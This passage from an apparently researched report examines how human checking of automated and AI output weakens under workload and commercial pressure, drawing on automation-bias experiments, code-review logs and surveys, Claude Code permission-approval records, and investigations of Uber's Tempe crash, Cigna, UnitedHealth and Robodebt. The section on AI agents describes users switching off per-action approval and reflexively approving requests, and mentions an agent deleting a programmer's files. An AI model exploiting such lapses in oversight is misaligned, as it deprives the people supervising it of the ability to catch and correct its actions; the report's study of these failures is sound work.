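In real work, radiologists would probably lose faith in a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, but in this study they had only 40 images in which to notice how often it was wrong.

In a more recent trial of a language model, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors are vulnerable to automation bias even when they know something about AI and can choose whether to use it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to error-free suggestions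 and others to suggestions with clinically significant errors planted in them. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning.

So training and a free choice did not fully protect them. But the trial, like the mammogram study, compared wrong advice with correct advice, so the gap includes both the missed benefit of correct advice and any harm from being misled. Separating the two would take another group that worked without AI.

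### Better tools and less effort

Reviewers may check too little even without time pressure. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a reviewer can either accept the AI's answer or make an effort and be certain of the right one. Suppose the effort offsets a fifth of the value of a correct decision. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worthwhile, because 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 is more than 0.75, and every decision ends up correct. Improving the AI to 85% makes the results worse, because the reviewer stops checking and 15% of decisions are then wrong.

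Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which applicants to interview for a job that needed strong maths. Each reviewed 44 CVs based on records from an international skills test, so the researcher knew the applicants' true ability. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They worked with no AI or with one of three tools, and those given a tool were told in their instructions how accurate it was.

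| | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent clearly less time on each CV than those with the weaker one, but about as long as those with no AI. It seems that the weaker tool made people more careful and the better one barely changed their effort. The number of clicks to open parts of a CV hardly differed.

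The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point advantage of the weaker AI could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also included the recruiters' confidence, the advantage was larger but only borderline significant. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though not significantly so. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who wrongly says in a popular account that they made worse ones.

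Recruiters with the better AI were about ten points less accurate than the tool alone. Those with the perfect AI were told that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations. They would have done better to accept them all. An employer whose reviewers are less accurate than the AI wouldn't gain much by giving them more time unless the reviewers also learned which recommendations to reject.

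The recruiters were not short of time. Dell'Acqua hired them for an hour, which is about 80 seconds per CV, though that hour also included reading instructions and answering a questionnaire. Most groups spent around 20 seconds on each CV.

Experience mattered in several of these studies. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker AI, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI's estimates. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. This suggests a firm could weaken its checking by replacing senior reviewers with cheaper junior ones, even if the time per case stayed the same. With the perfect AI, however, the experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones because they overrode it more.

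### What reviewers answer for

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will put their effort into whatever their employer rewards. The experiment in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) fits this fairly well. Participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than those who did not.

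Making a decision more important may not have the same effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deferred more to the AI when it was wrong, though this was only a trend. Participants who took longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. They chose their own pace, so the slower ones may just have been less sure about the AI.

Paying people to be accurate also has limits. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This could matter a good deal in a claims office, where a difficult claim often goes to a senior colleague because someone admits they don't know how to handle it.

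Perhaps accountability works better because people who expect to explain a decision look for reasons for it, whereas people who only worry about getting it wrong turn to the AI for reassurance. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some had an AI that discriminated and others had one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI led to less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected their choices.

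In interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override an AI. Nobody from those companies was present during the experiment, so the participants seem to have brought their employers' norms with them. People's accounts of their own motives are not very reliable, but of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to commercial pressure. It suggests that making reviewers accountable to their employer helps the people affected only if the employer wants what those people need.

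### From a short session to a working year

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from a backlog of specimens, not a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a backlog can hurry through the easy cases and save time for the hard ones, which a countdown prevents. Real pressure could therefore do less damage than the experiment suggests. It could also do more, because a backlog lasts all day and tires people out, whereas each countdown lasts ten seconds.

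The luggage experiment lasted about an hour, and half of its bags contained a weapon. A reviewer in an office might go days without seeing a serious error. Rasmussen describes people gradually learning that a shortcut usually works, but an hour is too short for that to happen. Most of the samples were also small. The pathology, mammogram, luggage and physician studies each had between 27 and 45 people, so they could miss modest effects or exaggerate the ones they found. The time limits came from the researchers, not from competition or cost targets.

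### Fewer human readings and more cancers found

A trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden avoided several of these problems because it took place within ordinary breast screening and followed the women afterwards. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, then one radiologist read most of the lower-risk examinations and two read those with the highest risk. The radiologists could also see suspicious areas that the AI had marked. In interim results, this procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

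Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the saving led to more missed cancers.

So a large cut in human checking can accompany better detection, and is not lax in itself. The clinics used the AI to decide which examinations were worth a second reading, and a person still looked at every examination. They did not ask radiologists to read faster. In terms of Naito's inequality, the clinics reduced the amount of review that most cases needed, whereas the imaginary claims office gave every case a quarter of the time it needed.

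The result is consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, because an AI can mislead people when it is wrong and still help overall if it is right often enough. The trial measured the overall effect, which a hospital needs to know before it removes a reader.

An insurer could test a planned cut in much the same way, by randomly assigning claims to the old and new procedures and comparing the errors. It would have to look harder for errors, because a customer whose valid claim is refused may accept the decision, whereas a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time.

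## Company records and staff surveys on reviewing AI output

Company records can show what happens to the checking of AI output when an employer, rather than an experimenter, sets the pace and keeps it up for months. The most detailed records come from software companies, because programmers' tools log every check.

In code review, a programmer submits a proposed change to a product's code, and a colleague reads it, comments on any problems and either approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, the programmer merges the change into the product.

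### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It draws on records of 196,212 proposed changes and logs of who used AI coding tools and how much.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the programmers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by merged changes per engineer each month. Reviewing other people's changes didn't count, so the goal favoured the part of the job that managers could most easily measure. It isn't clear whether competitors or investors prompted the goal.

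The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active programmers proposed an average of 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of proposed changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. In most of the other human reviews, the reviewer approved the change without writing a comment. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

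Because volume tripled, these percentages are easier to understand as numbers of changes. For every 100 changes that programmers proposed before the order, they proposed about 310 by the end:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with comments | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled. So each reviewer seems to have done about as much careful reviewing as before, with the extra changes approved quickly, reviewed by AI or not reviewed at all. This looks more like Naito's inequality, in which the work outgrows the available reviewer time, than like reviewers losing interest.

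An approval without comment can still be careful, because a reviewer may read every line of a good change and have nothing to add. Reviewers approved half of all changes without comment even before the order.

Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI's work either; the lighter checking applied to code in general. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

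### Adopting AI and being told to adopt it

He and colleagues designed their study to estimate how much a programmer's output rises when that programmer starts using AI, not whether the order caused checking to become less thorough.

Programmers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Suppose a programmer submits 20 changes a month before using AI and 26 afterwards, a rise of 30%. If those colleagues submitted 10% more over the same period, the estimated effect of AI is about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). This assumes that without AI, the programmer's output would have grown by the same percentage as the colleagues' output. At the company studied, output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and by April 2026 the gain had grown to about 1.5 times.

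The order can't be studied this way because it reached everyone on the same day. No group of programmers was exempt, so anything else that happened at the company around June 2025 could look like an effect of the order. Output changed little at that date, but the order may well have led people to try AI and so contributed to gains that came months later.

The figures on review are simple before-and-after comparisons. Automated review spread through the whole company around the time of the order. Afterwards it covered 82% of changes, whether or not the author used AI that month. No group kept the old arrangements, so He and colleagues report the trend without estimating its cause.

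The surge in volume is the most obvious explanation for the fall in human review, but managers may also have decided that AI reviewers had become good enough to replace people on routine changes. Late in the period, the company decided to start sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Whether this made oversight lax depends on what the AI reviewers missed.

The company was also unusual in paying for AI coding tools without limits on use and in having many new projects, where AI helped most. He and colleagues regard their estimates of the gain as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. A firm with slower adoption would presumably put less strain on its reviewers.

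### Which defects the quality measures miss

Reversals declined slightly as a share of all changes, whereas that share should have risen if weaker review had let a larger share of bad changes through. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But programmers reverse a change only after noticing a fault and tracing it to that change, and even then they may repair the fault instead. An undiscovered security hole won't lead to a reversal, and neither will code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The researchers had no records of service failures or customer-reported bugs.

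Shares can also mislead when volume is growing this fast. Reversals per programmer rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in changes overall, so their share fell even though their number grew. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. Programmers may have finally had time to fix old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which without the company's bug reports.

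The study provides good evidence that checking changed when volume surged, much weaker evidence about whether more errors got through, and none about harm to the company's customers.

### Approving more with experience

Reviewers might also check less because they get used to an AI that is usually right. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code, which 400 repeat reviewers submitted to public software projects over seven months.

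The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30% of reviews to 37%, and requests for changes fell from 11% to 6%. The remaining reviews contained only comments. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments per review on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median time before a reviewer responded rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because changes waited in longer queues.

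Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best. They reason that people whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. But they measured comments, and a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code.

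Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months. This suggests reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, but it is also what one would expect if the agents were improving.

A better test is whether approvals rose with reviewers' experience or with the date. They rose with the number of agent-written changes a person had already reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. If the agents had improved, approvals should have risen with the date even among people who were new to reviewing them. The result favours habituation, but only slightly, because half of the reviewers had submitted 17 reviews or fewer and each person's experience grows as time passes.

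### What reviewers say about pressure

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers whether they felt hurried, which logs can't show. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, they interviewed 24 programmers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590. They don't name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

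Some of the questions asked people to compare their reviewing with the time before AI helped to write code:

| Since AI-assisted coding began | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

The remaining respondents saw no change. There was no clear increase in colleagues merging a change before the respondent could review it.

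In interviews, some reviewers said they felt pressure to avoid holding up their colleagues, and others felt pushed by the people whose changes they were reviewing. One said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another complained that leaders expect AI to finish a task in 40 minutes and allow no time for reviewing the result. A third mentioned having to merge three changes a week, and interviewees thought that such numbers might count for more in performance reviews. These accounts are some of the more direct evidence that managers' expectations, as well as the volume of work, affect how people check.

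These figures need some caution. Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people and got usable answers from 9%, or 6% counting only those who finished the survey. They also put many questions to only a random part of the sample, so most of the comparison questions had just 242 to 317 answers. A result like the 47% could be off by about six points either way through chance alone.

The low response rate is a bigger problem because its effect is unknown. The most overloaded reviewers may have been too busy to answer, or especially keen to complain. The study shows how much the choice of participants can matter. The interviewees, most of them recruited because they reviewed a lot, described authors who ignored their comments and repeated the same mistakes. The survey respondents, who came from a random sample, said on balance that these problems had become less common.

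Self-reports can also err in either direction. People may be reluctant to admit careless reviews in a survey run by their employer's researchers, even an anonymous one, or they may remember the time before AI as better than it was. A less thorough review is not always a worse one. In the same survey, 71% said they now concentrated more on larger matters such as a change's design and purpose, which may be sensible if AI finds the small mistakes.

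### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Some people supervise an AI agent while it works instead of reviewing the finished product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presents records of how they do this. Anthropic's agent Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. At the time of the study, it asked for permission before each action by default.

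Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval of everything in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

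That is plausible, but the same records are also consistent with less active supervision. A user who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing permission, but one who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore be corrections that users would previously have made by refusing permission. Others have little to do with oversight. In a large sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions probably also trusted the agent from the start, so the figures don't show how much any one person changed.

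Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and suggested that many do so by reflex. The company was announcing an automated check to replace those requests, so it had a reason to present manual approval as weak.

As Kasneci and Kasneci warn, an approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of requests. The rejection rate for the plans that Claude presents before starting a task is more informative. Users reject 39% of them, so people evidently do read and object when they have something substantial to judge, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach and not because it contains an error. In 25% of interactive sessions, permission requests are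 turned off from the start, so nobody approves individual actions in those sessions.

When the agent deletes a programmer's files, the programmer bears much of the harm, so their liability share, in the terms of the economic models, is high. If programmers stop reading the requests even so, making firms pay for more of the harm they cause might not be enough to keep individual reviewers attentive.

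### Surveys of unchecked AI use at work

Outside software, most of the evidence is self-reported. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the survey, but researchers at the University of Melbourne designed, ran and analysed it independently.

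Half of the employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest this pressure may make unchecked use worse, though they present this as a possibility, not a finding. They also point to a lack of training and guidance, which could lead to unchecked use even in an office without that pressure.

The two-in-three figure is the share of people who skipped the check, so it doesn't show how often they skipped it or whether the output was a customer's contract or a slide title. The figure is also getting old, because the survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), before most offices had used AI agents.

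In a 2026 survey, the research group Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed American adults about their use of AI for ten kinds of task. Respondents had used 66% of the outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and had thoroughly reworked or redone 5%. The similarity to Gillespie and colleagues' two in three is a coincidence, because these figures measure editing rather than checking, and someone can check an output carefully and then use it unchanged.

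Polls by companies that sell AI products are weaker evidence, although they often get more attention. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reported under its headline that a third of workers rarely check AI output before using it. The poll came from Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs. On Resume Now's page, 40% of the workers say they review AI output every time and another 25% say they do so most of the time. Nearly half of the workers counted as rarely checking say they review it when something seems off. The same answers would have supported a headline saying that most workers usually check. A single poll also can't show whether checking is falling.

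WalkMe, another company that sells AI software, has run its poll for three years and so can report trends. None of the reported figures measures whether workers check AI output, although Fortune (2026) says the latest results show a workforce that has "stopped policing itself." The trends concern honesty: the share of workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 49% to 33% in a year, and fewer admitted pretending to know about AI in meetings. In the same poll, 90% said they felt confident using AI. As a seller of workplace software, WalkMe benefits if employers believe that their staff need help with AI, and it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

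### Where records and self-reports agree

He and colleagues' company logs and Newman and colleagues' survey both suggest that human review has become less thorough as AI writes more of the code. The two sources support each other because they have different weaknesses. The fall in written comments in the logs might only mean that the code has improved, but better code wouldn't explain why survey respondents say they review less thoroughly than they wanted to. Respondents may misremember their own effort, but the logs don't depend on memory.

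Both sources also suggest that AI reviewers do part of the checking without reducing the load on human reviewers. At He and colleagues' company, the slowest tenth of changes that received human comments used to take at least 63 hours from first draft to merging. That rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026, when AI was reviewing most changes. Changes overall began to move faster again, mainly because a smaller share went through careful human review.

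In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review. These respondents reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't used it, probably because people turn to AI when their backlog grows.

Neither the logs nor the survey shows an obvious decline in quality, but both results depend on errors that somebody noticed. In the logs, reversals fell slightly as a share of all changes, but programmers can reverse only the faults that someone has found. Of the survey respondents who answered, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, though they couldn't take into account the issues they had missed. In the same survey, 54% said that AI's comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half of the time, which they could know only when a person had found the rest.

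## Investigations of oversight failures in organisations that use automated systems

An official investigation starts from a known harm, unlike company logs and staff surveys. Investigators can often demand emails, video and internal plans, so they can sometimes find evidence for every step from pressure to harm. Lawsuits and journalists also uncover internal records, although an allegation in a lawsuit is much weaker evidence than an investigator's finding.

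### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

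| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have her in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system calculates that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for a second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
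| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms and the operator could take over if the danger was real. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash, and not just to make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test system's radar. So in an emergency the design depended on the operator, Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

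Uber had made operators' lapses in attention harder to catch. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars and that the tablet had made recording simple enough for one person. A spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the second person had never been there for safety. But the NTSB concluded that a second operator could have spotted a hazard or reminded the first to watch the road, and that a lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

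Each car also had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

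The NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture" for these gaps. It did not mention commercial pressure in its findings, and the evidence of that pressure comes from journalists. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites reports that Uber moved to one operator despite some employees' safety concerns and planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. The company was losing very large sums, hoped to save money by not paying drivers, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

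According to Business Insider, Uber's self-driving cars were struggling to reach an internal goal of 13 miles between interventions, and staff were anxious about a test ride planned for the new chief executive in April. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager emailed executives a safety warning a few days before the fatal crash.

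The role of commercial pressure is clearer in the use of a single operator than in the decision to turn off the braking. Uber itself linked the single operator to its wish to run more cars, and a second operator would probably have noticed a television show playing. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* reports that employees and internal documents traced the braking decision partly to a desire to impress the chief executive. The NTSB gives only technical reasons. Both explanations could be true, since braking hard at false alarms is unsafe and also makes a poor impression.

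Tiring shifts and pressure to skip breaks apparently did not contribute to this crash. Two former operators told CityLab that their shifts of eight to ten hours were tiring, and one said managers had pushed him to skip breaks, although Uber said operators could rest whenever they needed to. But Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

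### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

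In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, Wamsley (2019) quotes a law professor who warned that the decision did not exonerate the company. Uber had already reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on her personal phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash only a matter of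 time.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had some control. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly and had barely checked whether she was doing it.

When Uber resumed testing its self-driving cars in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. So better oversight was feasible, though testing became much slower. By late 2019, Uber was running its cars only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles per hour.

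### Cigna's batch denials

Unlike Vasquez, who had long stretches with nothing to do, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had far more cases than they could examine. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews to describe a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. When the two don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed off on these denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

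The documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

The reporting also explains why the speed saved Cigna money. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it. For small claims, it was cheaper to pay. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that the change would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Reviewing each of those claims the ordinary way would probably have cost more than the denials saved.

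Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Reviewers paid or judged on that count would have the incentive Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, but the reporting doesn't establish whether the scorecards affected anyone's pay.

The harm is harder to measure. ProPublica follows one patient, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose claim for a $350 vitamin D test Cigna denied. He kept appealing until an outside reviewer found, seven months after the test, that he had needed it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If people with valid claims appealed no more often than others, appeals would lead Cigna to pay for at most one in twenty wrongly denied claims.

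None of this shows how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If the system's list was right nearly every time, signing it quickly would do little damage. According to a congressional committee cited by ProPublica, patients in Cigna's Medicare plans (private plans within the US government's insurance programme for older people) appealed about a fifth of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. But those refusals came from a different process, and patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal.

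Cigna disputes much of this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine tests. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays rather than whether a patient gets care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

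Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but allowed those for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)). The patients argue in part that California law requires a licensed doctor to decide whether care was medically necessary.

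By August 2026, two of the original plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs file their request by 29 October to represent a wider group of patients, with arguments continuing into 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

The best evidence so far is for a link between quick denials and saving money, which appears in Cigna's own documents and in the system designer's account. How carefully the doctors checked is in dispute, and the number of wrong denials is unknown.

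### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, alleges more direct pressure on reviewers. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and cut off care that its Medicare plans should have covered.

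The health news outlet STAT reported that month that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 3% of the tool's predictions, and later within 1%. If that is right, staff had a target for agreeing with the tool. Even averaged over many patients, a 1% margin would leave very little room for their own judgement.

The company denies using the tool to decide coverage, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. A spokesperson said the tool helps families and care providers plan, that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

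The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Social media posts often present the 90% figure as the tool's error rate, and Potter (2026) responds to a wave of them in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. On the complaint's numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. An appeal also tests the insurer's final decision, which may differ from what the tool predicted.

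In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce some or all of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). They include records of whether the company designed its AI tool to override doctors' judgement (Albarazi, 2026, *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*). Those records could show whether the alleged targets existed and what happened to staff who missed them.

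In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)). By late September no court had decided whether the main allegations were true.

### Robodebt and the search for savings

Unlike Cigna and UnitedHealth, Australia's Robodebt scheme had no competitors or shareholders, so it is a useful test of whether oversight can fail in much the same way without a market. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI.

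The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. It compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits until June. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The system would then calculate a debt they did not owe.

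Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. The scheme largely removed that step and left recipients to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. By late 2016, the department was starting as many as 20,000 cases a week, roughly the number it had previously handled in a year.

The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, traced the scheme to a search for budget savings, which officials expected to exceed A$1 billion. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income was not a lawful basis for these welfare debts, and that the proposal taken to cabinet the next year did not mention this problem. The commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

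When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

Unlike in the Uber case, much of the blame went to senior people. The commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name and, in a sealed chapter, referred some individuals to other authorities. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct.

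Of all these cases, Robodebt has the strongest evidence connecting pressure to harm, because the commission could question the people involved and read confidential government papers. But giving reviewers more time would not have been enough, because even a careful official who followed the averaging rule would have produced the same false debt. Officials needed to check the actual pay records, and the scheme's savings depended on obtaining those records much less often.

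Oversight can collapse without competition, although pressure to save money may damage it in a similar way to competition. A monopoly can even make things worse in one respect, because people on benefits could not take their claims to another government, whereas an insurer that treats customers badly may lose some of them.

### The strike on a school in Minab

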